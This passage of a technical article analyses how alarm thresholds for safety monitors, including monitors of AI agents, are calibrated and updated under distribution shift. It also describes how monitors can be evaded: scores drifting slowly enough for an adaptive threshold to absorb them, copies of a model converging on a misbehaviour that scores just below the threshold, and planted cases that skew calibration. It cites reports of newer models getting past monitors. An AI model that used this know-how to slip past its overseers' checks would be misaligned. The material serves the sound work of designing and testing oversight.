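A domain with enough labelled cases should have its own threshold. For a new domain, or one with too few cases, the operator can use the largest threshold from earlier domains, provided there are at least 19 of them and the new domain plausibly belongs among them. If the earlier thresholds are estimated from samples, 24 domains with 459 cases each are enough. Meanwhile, the operator can label harmless cases from the new domain until there are enough to set its own threshold.

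With fewer domains, a margin makes sense only when something other than the data limits the shift, such as a staged launch. If the false-alarm rate on existing traffic is at most 0.5% and the operator limits the new domain to at most 0.5% of harmless traffic, the overall rate stays below 1% even if every harmless case in the new domain raises an alarm. This protects the reviewers' workload but doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for the new domain's users. If neither the data nor the operator can limit the shift, the operator can't certify any threshold for that domain until labelled cases arrive.

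## Updating the threshold during deployment

An operator can also adjust the threshold while the monitor is running, raising it when there are too many alarms and lowering it when there are too few. Software that does this after every case can hold the long-run alarm rate at 1% through any change in traffic. But the alarm rate returns to 1% whether the scores rose for a harmless reason or a dangerous one, so the adjustment can hide a change the operator needs to know about.

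### A threshold that follows the scores

The standard method is adaptive conformal inference. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction sets, but it also works for alarms. After each case, the software changes the threshold *q* by this rule:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + *η* × (*a*ₜ − *α*)

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if case *t* raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target alarm rate, and *η* is the gain, which sets the step size. With a 1% target and a gain of 0.01, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each case without an alarm lowers it by 0.0001, so 99 cases without an alarm offset one alarm.

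When the operator adds up the changes over *n* cases, all the intermediate thresholds cancel. If *A* of the cases raised an alarm, then

*q*end − *q*start = *η* × (*A* − *αn*)

and dividing by *ηn* gives

*A*/*n* − *α* = (*q*end − *q*start) / (*ηn*)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because it falls when it is above 1, where no score exceeds it, and rises when it is below 0, where every score does. After *n* cases, the alarm rate therefore differs from its target by at most (1 + *η*)/(*ηn*). With a gain of *η* = 0.01, that is about one percentage point after 10,000 cases and 0.01 percentage points after a million.

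The long-run alarm rate matches the target even if the scores drift, jump or depend on each other, because the derivation requires no assumptions about where the scores come from.

Gibbs and Candès adjust a percentile of recent scores instead of the threshold itself, with the same kind of guarantee. They tested the method on predictions of stock market volatility that were supposed to be right 90% of the time. The adaptive percentile performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. They highlighted four on which a fixed percentile clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive percentile's success rate over two-year windows varied no more than would be expected by chance.

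The right gain depends on how quickly the traffic changes. If the gain is too small, the threshold lags behind the traffic, and if it is too large, the threshold jumps around even when nothing has changed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes DtACI, a later method that runs several gains at once and has bounds on its error over short periods.

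### Matching the target without catching anything

The guarantee holds even for a useless monitor. If a broken monitor gives every case a score of 0.5, the threshold drifts down until it is just below 0.5. The next case then raises an alarm, and the threshold jumps back up. With a 1% target, exactly one case in 100 raises an alarm, and which one has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

The rule also controls the rate of all alarms, not the false-alarm rate. If misbehaviour rises to 5% of traffic and the target stays at 1%, the monitor can flag at most a fifth of the misbehaving cases in the long run. A better monitor would have the same limit, because the update raises the threshold after true alarms as well as false ones.

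To control the false-alarm rate, the operator should update the threshold only after harmless cases. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) do this for a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at its task. They update the threshold only after successful runs, because only those can produce false alarms. In simulation, this kept the false-alarm rate near its 10% target except when two kinds of drift occurred at once. Updating after every run would instead have held the rate of all alarms, both true and false, at 10%.

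Even the corrected rule controls only the overall false-alarm rate, so coding tasks could still have a much higher rate than chats. An operator who wants a 1% rate in each domain can update a separate threshold for each, although domains with little traffic will take longer to reach 1%.

### A fixed number of extra alarms

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how much warning an adaptive threshold gives when something goes wrong. Suppose a fault raises every score by *δ* and the scores stay at the new level. The alarm rate returns to normal once the threshold has also risen by about *δ*. Each alarm beyond the expected number raises the threshold by *η*, so the fault produces about

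*δ* / *η*

extra alarms in total. For a rise of 0.5 and a gain of 0.01, that is 0.5/0.01 = 50 alarms. After those, the alarm rate is back at 1%, even if the fault lasts for years.

Atarmla proves that the total number of extra alarms is within one of *δ*/*η* when the random variation in scores is independent from case to case and can take any value. In all 50 simulated runs with a gain *η* of 0.05, rises *δ* of 0.5 to 3.0 produced exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alarms.

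If the scores instead rise slowly, by *c* per case, the threshold has to rise by *c* per case to keep up. It does so when the alarm rate is

*α* + *c* / *η*

If the gain is 0.01 and scores rise by 0.00001 per case, the alarm rate goes from 1% to 1.1%. Over 50,000 cases, the scores rise by 0.5 and there are again 50 extra alarms, but spread among 500 expected ones. In one of Atarmla's simulations with a 10% target, a sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual rise twice as large never pushed it above 14%.

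The formula applies until the alarm rate reaches 100%. If the scores rise faster than the threshold can, almost every case raises an alarm.

Whether anyone notices 50 extra alarms depends on how the operator judges the count. Suppose a service handles a million cases a day, with about 10,000 alarms. If alarms were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 100, and 50 extra alarms would look like chance. But an adaptive threshold makes the count much steadier, because a run of alarms raises the threshold and makes further alarms less likely. Over a long period, Atarmla's approximation for the standard deviation of the count is

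√(*α*(1 − *α*) / (*ηφ*))

where *φ* is the density of scores at the threshold. For bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, this comes to about six alarms, so 50 extra would be a very clear signal.

In a simulation, Atarmla compared two detectors that monitored the alarm rate for drift, one using the correct standard deviation and one treating alarms as independent. Neither gave a warning when there was no drift. When drift raised the alarm rate from 10% to 11.2%, the first detected it in all 40 runs and the second in none.

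The operator can get the same information by logging the threshold, since excess alarms and threshold movement are the same quantity in different units. An operator would easily notice a threshold 0.5 higher than at launch, but can't tell from either record whether the scores rose because of a fault or because of harmless traffic.

### Faults that look like harmless drift

A second result in the paper applies to any detector that sees only scores. If the detector must tolerate harmless drift of up to *v* per case, the operator can't rely on it to detect faults that change the scores by up to 2*v* per case.

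In the proof, each score is the sum of random noise, harmless drift *d*ₜ and the effect of a fault *f*ₜ. The drift and the fault effect both start at zero. The detector's probability of a false warning must be at most *α* for every harmless drift that changes by at most *v* per case.

1. Take any fault that changes by at most 2*v* per case, and suppose the harmless drift happens to be *d*ₜ = −*f*ₜ/2. This drift changes by at most *v* per case, so the detector has to tolerate it.
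2. The scores are then noise plus *f*ₜ/2.
3. A harmless drift of *f*ₜ/2 with no fault at all would give scores with exactly the same distribution, and the detector has to tolerate that drift too.
4. The detector therefore gives a warning with probability at most *α* in both situations.

The proof doesn't depend on the fault's final size, so a fault that grows slowly enough can grow without limit and without being detected. Collecting more scores doesn't help. The proof describes a worst case, in which harmless drift partly cancels the fault. Without harmless drift, it rules out detection only for faults that grow by up to *v* per case, and a detector might catch faster ones.

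An adaptive threshold determines the value of *v*. In the example with a gain of 0.01, if the operator treats any alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target as normal, the monitor compensates for drift of up to 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per case. If every later check has to accept such drift as normal, harmless drift can hide a fault of up to 0.00002 per case, which adds up to 1.0 over 50,000 cases.

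A larger gain makes faults harder to detect, because the threshold keeps up with faster drift and a sudden fault produces fewer extra alarms. A smaller gain produces more false alarms after a harmless change. If a new group of users raises every score by 0.5, a gain of 0.001 leads to 500 extra false alarms before the rate returns to normal. Someone who understands the update rule could also move the scores slowly on purpose, so that the threshold keeps up with them.

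### Reviewers see only the alarms

Labels can reveal faults that scores alone can't, but in most monitoring systems the labels come from people reviewing alarms. Reviewers identify the false alarms, but misses go unrecorded because nobody reads the cases that didn't trigger an alarm.

This is usually enough to control false alarms. The operator can raise the threshold after a false alarm, leave it alone after a genuine one, and lower it slightly after each silent case, treating every silent case as harmless. Some silent cases are really misses, which makes the threshold a little too low. If there are *M* misses for every *H* harmless cases, the long-run false-alarm rate is

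*α* × (1 + *M*/*H*)

If the monitor misses half of the runs in which an agent misbehaves, a 1% target for the false alarm rate becomes an actual rate of 1.01% when the agent misbehaves in 2% of its runs, and 1.75% when it misbehaves in 60% of them.

Applying the same idea to misses fails badly if reviewers see only alarms. To hold the miss rate at 5%, the update should lower the threshold after each miss and raise it slightly after each detection. But these reviewers never find a miss, so the threshold rises after each detection until the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm, while the recorded miss rate stays at zero.

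No update rule can estimate how many harmful cases the monitor misses from reviewed alarms alone. The same alarms and reviews could come from a service where every case that raised no alarm is harmless, or from one where thousands are harmful. To tell these two situations apart, someone has to label some of the cases that raised no alarm, preferably chosen at random.

### Kotte's test of adaptive thresholds

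Kotte tested adaptive thresholds on a system that releases a language model's answer only when its confidence score is high enough. At most 10% of the released answers may be wrong. Kotte calibrated the system on one dataset and used it on another in 16 transfers, for example from one collection of factual questions to another.

The models gave wrong answers to between 40% and 84% of the new inputs, so the abstention floor described earlier applies. The proof takes one line. If the system releases a share *p* of the answers, the wrong ones make up at most *αp* of all answers among those released and at most 1 − *p* among those withheld. The overall error rate *μ* therefore satisfies

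*μ* ≤ *αp* + (1 − *p*)

and rearranging gives a withheld share of at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*). For these datasets, even a perfect confidence score would have to withhold between 33% and 82% of the answers.

A fixed threshold exceeded the 10% limit on 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The few runs that met the limit withheld nearly everything.

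There are two reasons not to attribute these failures to adaptive updating in general. First, Kotte's update controls a joint error rate, the share of all answers that are both released and wrong. If 40% of a system's answers were wrong and it released a random quarter of all its answers, the joint rate would be 10%, but 40% of the released answers would still be wrong. Second, the update as printed lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which releases more answers instead of fewer. If the experiments used that formula, they didn't test a working adaptive threshold.

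Kotte also tested a rule that uses feedback on whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. For each candidate threshold, the rule maintains an upper bound on the error rate that is valid at all times, and it releases answers only at thresholds whose bound is within the limit. The error rate stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers, and on easier data the rule still released 65% to 97% of the answers.

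By contrast, the paper shows that a guarantee is impossible under partial feedback, where the system learns only about the answers it released. No rule that ever releases an answer can guarantee that the error rate among released answers always stays within the limit. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%.

That argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on partial feedback. The same adversary defeats a rule with full feedback, because that rule also has to decide before the label is revealed. The full-feedback rule avoids the problem because its guarantee instead covers the average expected error among all past cases above a threshold, including withheld ones. The reason to label withheld answers is that they reveal errors in scores the system hasn't yet acted on.

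An operator who reviews only the cases the monitor stopped can control false alarms but has no evidence about misses. Kotte's partial-feedback system has the opposite limitation, because it gets feedback only on the answers it let through. That feedback reveals its harmful errors but not the good answers it withheld by mistake.

### What extra labels can buy

Methods published in 2026 differ in how many labels they need and what they guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) covers operators who keep adding cases to the calibration set and compute a new threshold each time. A 95% guarantee for each threshold doesn't give 95% confidence that all of them keep the error rate within the limit. With the usual safety margins, the true error rate will almost surely exceed the limit at some point, and keep doing so from time to time.

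The method uses a wider margin so that, with 95% confidence, every threshold in the sequence keeps the false alarm rate within the limit. For a 1% limit, the formula needs 718 harmless cases before it gives any usable threshold, compared with 299 for a single calibration. With 10,000 cases, it allows 63 calibration alarms, compared with 83 under the single-use rule. The margin shrinks about as fast as mathematically possible.

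The guarantee requires independent cases from the deployment distribution, or exact importance weights if the distribution has changed. It protects an operator who recalibrates often, but not against unknown shift.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, combine adaptive updating with weights that favour past prompts resembling the current one. When nothing similar is available, their method relies on the most recent prompts. It needs to learn each prompt's true risk after the decision. They prove that the update alone provides the long-run guarantee, whatever the weights are, so the weights can improve behaviour only over shorter periods.

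They tested this on simulated streams with abrupt shifts. The table gives the share of cases above the threshold. The target share was 10%.

| Method | Whole stream | First 150 cases after a shift | Worst run of 120 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recent cases only, no adaptive update | 14.6% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| Adaptive update, short window | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
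| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

The adaptive update accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with equally strict ordinary adaptive thresholds, PromptShift-CRC improved the rate after a shift by at most about half a percentage point, and DtACI did as well or better in most tests. In the worst runs, even the best method had a stretch at nearly 16%, so a long-run average is a poor guide to the rate in any particular hour.

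Results on real model outputs were similar. When the prompts given to GPT-2 changed in toxicity, the rate just after a shift was 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 10.0% with a short adaptive window and 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC. A longer adaptive window did slightly better, at 9.3%. PromptShift-CRC's main advantage is that nobody has to choose the window length. Its measure of how unusual a prompt is did not reliably predict errors, so that measure would make a poor warning signal.

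*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reweights calibration data as traffic changes, using running estimates of the importance weights. The paper reports that this method controls hallucinations better than existing methods on data that include real user prompts. A simplified version performed about as well as PromptShift-CRC in Opoku and Banahene's simulations.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs far fewer labels. For each case, the system either makes a prediction or requests the true label, and it gets no feedback on its predictions. It requests labels at random, so the labelled cases represent all the traffic, including cases that an alarm reviewer would never see. It uses these labels to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed, and over time gives more weight to the better ones.

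They tested the method on harmful and harmless prompts, using a small classifier trained only on plainly worded ones. The classifier chose among 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on plain prompts to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With the correct labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method came fairly close to the performance of adaptive conformal inference with the correct labels for all of them. It needed somewhat longer lists of candidate labels to include the correct one equally often.

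The formal guarantee is much weaker than this performance. The expected share of correct predictions is at least a level chosen by the operator minus

(2√(ln *m*) + 1) / ∛*n*

for *m* candidate thresholds and *n* cases. With 32 thresholds and the 6,404 rewritten prompts in the test, that is 25 percentage points. Getting it below one point would take about 105 million cases. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their behaviour in response to the system.

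| Method | Labels needed | Guarantee | Gain in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hultberg and colleagues | A growing set of independent deployment cases | Every threshold within the limit, with stated confidence | Safe repeated recalibration, for somewhat more data |
| Opoku and Banahene | The true risk of every case | Long-run rate close to the target for any sequence | At most about half a point over ordinary adaptive thresholds |
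| Skalse and colleagues | A random sample, about 5% in the safety test | Average success rate, minus a term that shrinks slowly | Close to adaptive inference with all labels |

Labelling random cases is still an inefficient way to find rare misses. If 100 cases in a million contain misbehaviour, labelling a random 5% means reading 50,000 cases to find about five examples.

### Updating, recalibrating or freezing

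Automatic updating suits a monitor whose main problem is reviewers' workload and whose harmless traffic changes too often for manual recalibration to be practical. Reviewers should label each alarm so that genuine ones don't raise the threshold. The operator should also set a maximum for the threshold. Once the threshold reaches that maximum, the long-run guarantee no longer holds and the alarm rate can climb above its target. The operator can tell from such a climb that the scores have moved further than expected.

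A fresh calibration is better than an adaptive threshold after a known break, such as a new model or domain. The old scores are a poor guide, and an adaptive threshold would produce a burst of false alarms, or miss cases if the scores fell, until it adjusted. When the break is not known in advance, a two-sample test on the scores can prompt a recalibration, but labels are better evidence that errors have increased.

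*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that needs few human labels because it also uses labels from another model. In a question-answering test, the true error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method gave a warning at about step 500, roughly 30 steps sooner than the comparison method but still about 220 steps late, so operators who wait for such a warning should expect a delay.

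Neither updating nor recalibrating helps if the monitor no longer ranks cases well. In recorded runs of real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues found that a frozen monitor's AUROC was only 0.536 after a switch to a new task or model version. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run raised it to 0.656. Refitting requires knowing how every run ended, and while robot operators usually have that information, operators of deception monitors usually don't.

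Keeping the threshold fixed between calibrations is the safer default when a miss could be catastrophic and nobody labels the cases that raise no alarm. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold adds almost no computation. A fixed threshold may produce too many false alarms when harmless traffic changes, but a fault that raises the scores will keep producing extra alarms until someone finds the cause.

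## When behaviour changes in response to the monitor

A fixed threshold gives people and models time to learn how to stay below it. If they adapt in this way, the guarantees an operator can still give depend on what the operator knows about how they adapt.

### When the developer changes the model

The easiest case is when the developer makes the change and can calculate how likely the old and new versions of the model are to take any given action. Suppose a company has labelled a sample of an agent's actions and then trains a more capable version. If the kinds of task stay the same, only the frequencies of the actions change, and the old labels still show which actions are harmful and which of those the monitor misses.

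Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to limit how far the new version may depart from the old one. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model takes each action *a* in a context *x*. If *π*₀ is the old policy and *π*₁ the new one, the capped policy is

*π*β(*a* | *x*) = min(*π*₁(*a* | *x*), *β* × *π*₀(*a* | *x*)) / *ψ*

where *β* is the cap and *ψ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small cap gives back the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

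The developer chooses the cap using labelled actions from the old policy. Each action's importance weight is its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old one. The developer can compute this ratio from the two models. Starting with the smallest cap and moving up, the developer calculates the weighted error rate at each cap, adding one extra case that counts as an error and has the largest possible weight. The developer chooses the last cap before this rate first exceeds the limit.

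Prinster and colleagues' method works for any bounded error, so the error could be a harmful action that raises no alarm. In an invented example, 70% of the old agent's actions are requests for approval, 29% are code edits and 1% are harmful actions that the monitor misses. The developer has 1,000 labelled actions from this agent, in the same proportions. For the new agent, the shares are 20%, 70% and 10%.

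| Cap | Asks for approval | Edits code | Missed harmful action | Weighted rate with the extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 2.5 | 21.6% | 75.7% | 2.7% | 2.96% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| None | 20% | 70% | 10% | 10.9% |

With a 3% limit, the developer can use a cap of 2.5, which keeps nearly all of the new agent's extra editing. To apply the cap, the system draws an action from the new model and keeps it with probability min(1, *βπ*₀/*π*₁), drawing again if it rejects the action. It keeps one in four of the missed harmful actions and all the others. The system rejects whatever the new model does much more often than the old one, so it doesn't have to recognise harm, but it would reject useful new behaviour just as readily.

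The error rate need not rise steadily with the cap, so the guarantee has an extra term:

expected error ≤ *α* + max(*α*, *B* − *α*) × *ε*

*B* is the largest possible error, which is 1 for a yes-or-no error, and *ε* is an upper bound on the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If *ε* is 1%, the guaranteed limit rises from 3% to 3.97%.

The guarantee also requires that the old policy meets the limit, that the contexts keep the same distribution and that the weights are exact. The second condition fails if users give the new agent harder tasks. The third is hard to meet over several rounds of retraining, where Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights. Long tasks are also a problem, because the ratio for a whole task is the product of the ratios for its steps. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 steps, it is about 117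 times as likely to take the whole sequence.

Prinster and colleagues tested the capped policy on two problems, neither involving a safety monitor. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The method held violations to the 20% target on three datasets while the learner's predictions improved. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of biomolecular design. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules without a cap, but capping kept the rate near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

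A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested only their rule for errors that can rise as a threshold becomes stricter. The share of retained claims that were false stayed within the limit, and the rule retained at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

### When behaviour moves smoothly with the threshold

An operator can't compute the probability that a user will reword a request, but may have reason to believe that a small change in the threshold causes only a small change in behaviour. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee from that assumption. Predictions are "performative" when they influence what they predict.

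To limit misses, the operator starts with a threshold so low that every case raises an alarm, and then raises it in steps. If *q*ₜ is the current threshold, the next one is the highest *q* for which

measured error at *q* + confidence width + *τ* × (*q* − *q*ₜ) ≤ *α*

The measured error comes from applying *q* to labelled cases collected while *q*ₜ was in force. The confidence width covers sampling error. The last term allows for changed behaviour, and *τ* must be at least as large as the true rise in error that such behaviour can cause per unit change in the threshold.

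Suppose the limit is 5%, the current threshold is 0.40, the confidence width is one percentage point and *τ* is 0.2. At 0.48, the measured error is 2.4% and the guard is 0.2 × 0.08, or 1.6 points. Adding the confidence width brings the total to 5%, so the operator moves to 0.48 and collects new cases there. If users have adapted and the measured error at 0.48 is now 3.2%, adding the confidence width gives 4.2%, which leaves 0.8 points for the next step. The guard resets to zero because the new data already include users' response to 0.48.

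The procedure stops when the next step would be smaller than a preset minimum. With the stated confidence, every threshold used along the way keeps the error within the limit, and the final error is no more than a chosen amount below that limit.

Li and colleagues simulated this with credit applications. A model predicted each applicant's risk of serious late payment, and applicants above the threshold went to human review. Every applicant who could get below the threshold by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. The procedure was meant to ensure, with 90% confidence, that at most 30% of all applicants would avoid review and then pay seriously late. It kept to this limit whenever *τ* was at least as large as the sensitivity they had measured, and for some smaller values. But the simulation gives little evidence about strict limits, because half the applicants in the data were late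 payers, so the 30% limit allowed 60% of late payers to avoid review.

Individual applicants in this simulation jump by 0.3, but their risks are spread out, so raising the threshold slightly lets only a few more of them fall below it and the error rate changes smoothly.

Copies of a single AI model may not be spread out in this way. Suppose one of them finds a way of misbehaving that always scores 0.45, and the others can find it too. Once the threshold passes 0.45, they can all use it without raising an alarm. If 10% of tasks involve misbehaviour, the share of tasks with missed misbehaviour could rise by nearly 10 percentage points between thresholds of 0.449 and 0.451. To allow for that, *τ* would have to be about 50, and a step of 0.01 would then need a guard of 50 percentage points. If the jump happens at a single threshold, no finite *τ* is large enough, and cases collected at lower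 thresholds give no warning of it.

### Calibrating against simulated responses

An operator who can simulate the likely responses to the monitor doesn't need behaviour to change smoothly. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) calibrate on the worst response to each case. To limit misses, the operator simulates the ways someone might disguise each misbehaving calibration case, and records the lowest score among the original and its disguised versions. The usual calibration rules then apply to these scores. If the lowest score for a new case is above the threshold, every simulated version of that case raises an alarm.

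The simulated responses can come from a model of what people gain and how much effort it takes them, from a random search for small changes that help, or from a language model playing the user. The method assumes that a disguise changes the input but not the label, so a reworded harmful request is still harmful. It also assumes that the set of responses doesn't depend on the final threshold. An operator can satisfy this second assumption by including the best response to every threshold they might choose.

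Csillag and colleagues tested the method on prediction sets that were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets contained it when people manipulated their data to get a favourable prediction. The last two columns use a model that was retrained repeatedly on manipulated data.

| Prediction task | Ordinary calibration | Strategic calibration | Ordinary, retrained model | Strategic, retrained model |
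|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students dropping out | 57% | 90% | 76% | 91% |
| Spam email | 15% | 91% | 40% | 90% |
| Online shopping revenue | 44% | 89% | 64% | 89% |

On spam, the method restored coverage partly by including both labels in more of its prediction sets, which leaves the classes undistinguished. With the first model, the average set grew by 1.06 labels out of a possible two. With the retrained model it grew by 0.38, so making the model harder to fool also reduced how much the sets had to grow to restore coverage.

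The guarantee covers only the responses that the operator simulated. When people put in more effort than the calibration allowed for, coverage generally fell below the target, except where the simulated effort was already so great that extra effort gained them little. Likewise, a threshold calibrated against 20 rewrites of each harmful request carries no guarantee against an attacker who tries 200.

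### Retraining until behaviour settles

Some operators retrain their monitor whenever behaviour changes, hoping both will eventually settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what a guarantee at that stable point would require. Their answer depends on a sensitivity *L*, an upper bound on how far the data distribution can shift, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor.

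They prove that if *L* is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee coverage in every such environment without sometimes returning the useless set of all labels. More data doesn't help, because each retraining can shift the data by as much as the operator has just learned. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so it takes four times as much data at *L* = 0.5 as at *L* = 0, and a hundred times as much at *L* = 0.9.

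Feedback magnifies estimation errors. Suppose the rate the operator wants to predict is *a* + *Lθ*, where *θ* is the operator's own prediction. The prediction is correct when *θ* = *a*/(1 − *L*), so an error of one percentage point in the estimate of *a* becomes an error of two points in *θ* at *L* = 0.5 and ten points at *L* = 0.9. Offsetting the tenfold increase at *L* = 0.9 means estimating *a* ten times as precisely, which takes about a hundred times as much data.

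Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate *L* with a bank that lends to applicants above a credit score. Here *L* is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 0.2 and the density is at most 2, *L* is 0.4 and the bank needs about 2.8 times as much data. A monitor has a high *L* if many cases lie close to its threshold and an alarm strongly affects what happens next.

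In a partly simulated test on credit data, the coverage of prediction intervals calibrated on historical records fell well below the 90% target as manipulation grew stronger. Retraining repeatedly and then calibrating on fresh data from the final predictor kept coverage close to the target, but made the intervals wider.

For safety monitors, this result is more useful as a warning than as a formula. *L* depends on how the operator measures the distance between two versions of a monitor, and there is no standard way to do that. The guarantee also applies only at the stable point, which users who keep inventing new disguises may never reach. Li and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, limits the error at every step on the way there.

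### Why false-alarm limits survive and miss limits don't

Often the operator has no reliable information about how behaviour will change in response to the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that recent models in AISI's tests got past a monitor of their actions more often than earlier ones.

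If misbehaviour can change in any way at all, a certificate for false alarms can still hold, but a certificate for misses can't.

Suppose an operator calibrates a threshold *q* on harmless cases and has 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. If misbehaviour then changes completely but harmless cases stay the same, the bound still holds with the same confidence, because neither the false-alarm rate nor the calculation of *q* involves misbehaving cases. This is true even if attackers know the threshold exactly.

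Suppose the operator has calibrated *q* on 10,000 misbehaving cases to keep the miss rate within 1%. If at least one way to misbehave scores *q* or less, and everyone who misbehaves switches to it, the miss rate becomes 100%. The 10,000 calibration cases are the same whether or not this switch happens later, so no calculation based on them can rule it out.

A threshold is safe against every such change in behaviour only if it is below the lowest score that misbehaviour can get. If misbehaviour can score as low as ordinary harmless work, that threshold flags almost everything. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a version of this for monitors that block an agent's actions. If disguised violations can get any score that harmless actions get, a monitor that must never miss one has to block every harmless action.

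When behaviour could change in any way in response to the monitor, an operator can therefore promise reviewers a manageable workload, but can report detection rates only for the kinds of misbehaviour they have tested.

### Harmless traffic can change too

The argument about false alarms assumes that harmless cases stay the same, but an attacker can change them. Suppose a service handles a million harmless transcripts with a 1% false-alarm rate. If an attacker sends 10,000 more requests that are harmless but certain to raise an alarm, the number of false alarms doubles to 20,000 and the false-alarm rate rises to 1.98%. Reviewers then have half as much time for each alarm, and an operator who raises the threshold to reduce their workload will miss more misbehaviour.

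Attackers who know when the operator collects calibration data can change the threshold with fewer planted cases. In the earlier example with 999 harmless cases, the threshold was the fifth-highest score, so five planted cases with very high scores are enough to set it.

The monitor's interventions also change behaviour. Ray describes two systems that have the same scores and produce identical logs when the monitor is off. After a first blocked action, one system stops safely, while the other tries a new violation. No analysis of those logs can tell the systems apart, so the operator has to run them with the monitor on.

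Ray ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a monitor that could block its calls, using 949 runs for each condition. A monitor based on a 3-billion-parameter model reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and five succeeded only with it. For a monitor based on a 7-billion-parameter model, which blocked far fewer calls, the counts were 29 and 22, respectively. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, although ordinary variation between runs could account for some of them.

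Setting the false-alarm limit per task avoids part of this problem. The monitor does not intervene before the first alarm, so until then an agent that is unaware of it behaves as it did in the unmonitored logs. Whether a task has at least one alarm depends only on behaviour before the first alarm. A per-step limit also counts the steps after a block, when the agent may retry the same action several times and trigger an alarm each time.

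### When scores can fall only so far

If the operator knows that disguise can lower a score by at most Δ, they can restore a limit on misses by lowering the threshold by Δ.

To prove this, let *S* be the score a misbehaving case would have had without a disguise, and *S*′ its score with one. A disguise lowers the score by at most Δ, so *S*′ ≥ *S* − Δ. If the monitor misses the disguised case at the new threshold, then *S*′ ≤ *q* − Δ, so *S* ≤ *q*. The monitor would therefore also have missed the case at the old threshold without a disguise, so the old limit on misses still holds.

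The price is a false alarm for every harmless case that scores between the two thresholds:

extra false-alarm rate = P(*q* − Δ < *S* ≤ *q* | harmless)

The table shows this for a hypothetical monitor. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 4 for misbehaving ones. The original threshold flags 1% of harmless cases and 95.3% of misbehaving ones.

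| Largest drop in score (Δ) | Detection if the threshold stays | False-alarm rate if the threshold falls by Δ | False alarms per million harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 3.4% | 33,900 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 9.2% | 92,400 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 372,100 |

The monitor in this example ranks cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but keeping detection at 95.3% despite a drop of one standard deviation still means about nine times as many false alarms.

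Ray's margin is in units of miss probability instead of score. The adversary may change what the monitor sees, for example by adding a fixed number of tokens to a tool's output, but not the action itself. Let *η* be the largest increase in the miss rate that this can cause at any threshold. If an agent takes *H* steps and the chance of an unsafe task must be at most *δ*, Ray calibrates the miss rate per step to

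*δ*/*H* − *η*

For a 5% limit over ten steps, the target without an adversary is 0.5% per step. If *η* is 0.2 percentage points, the target falls to 0.3%. If *η* is 0.5 points or more, the target is zero or negative and the method gives no threshold.

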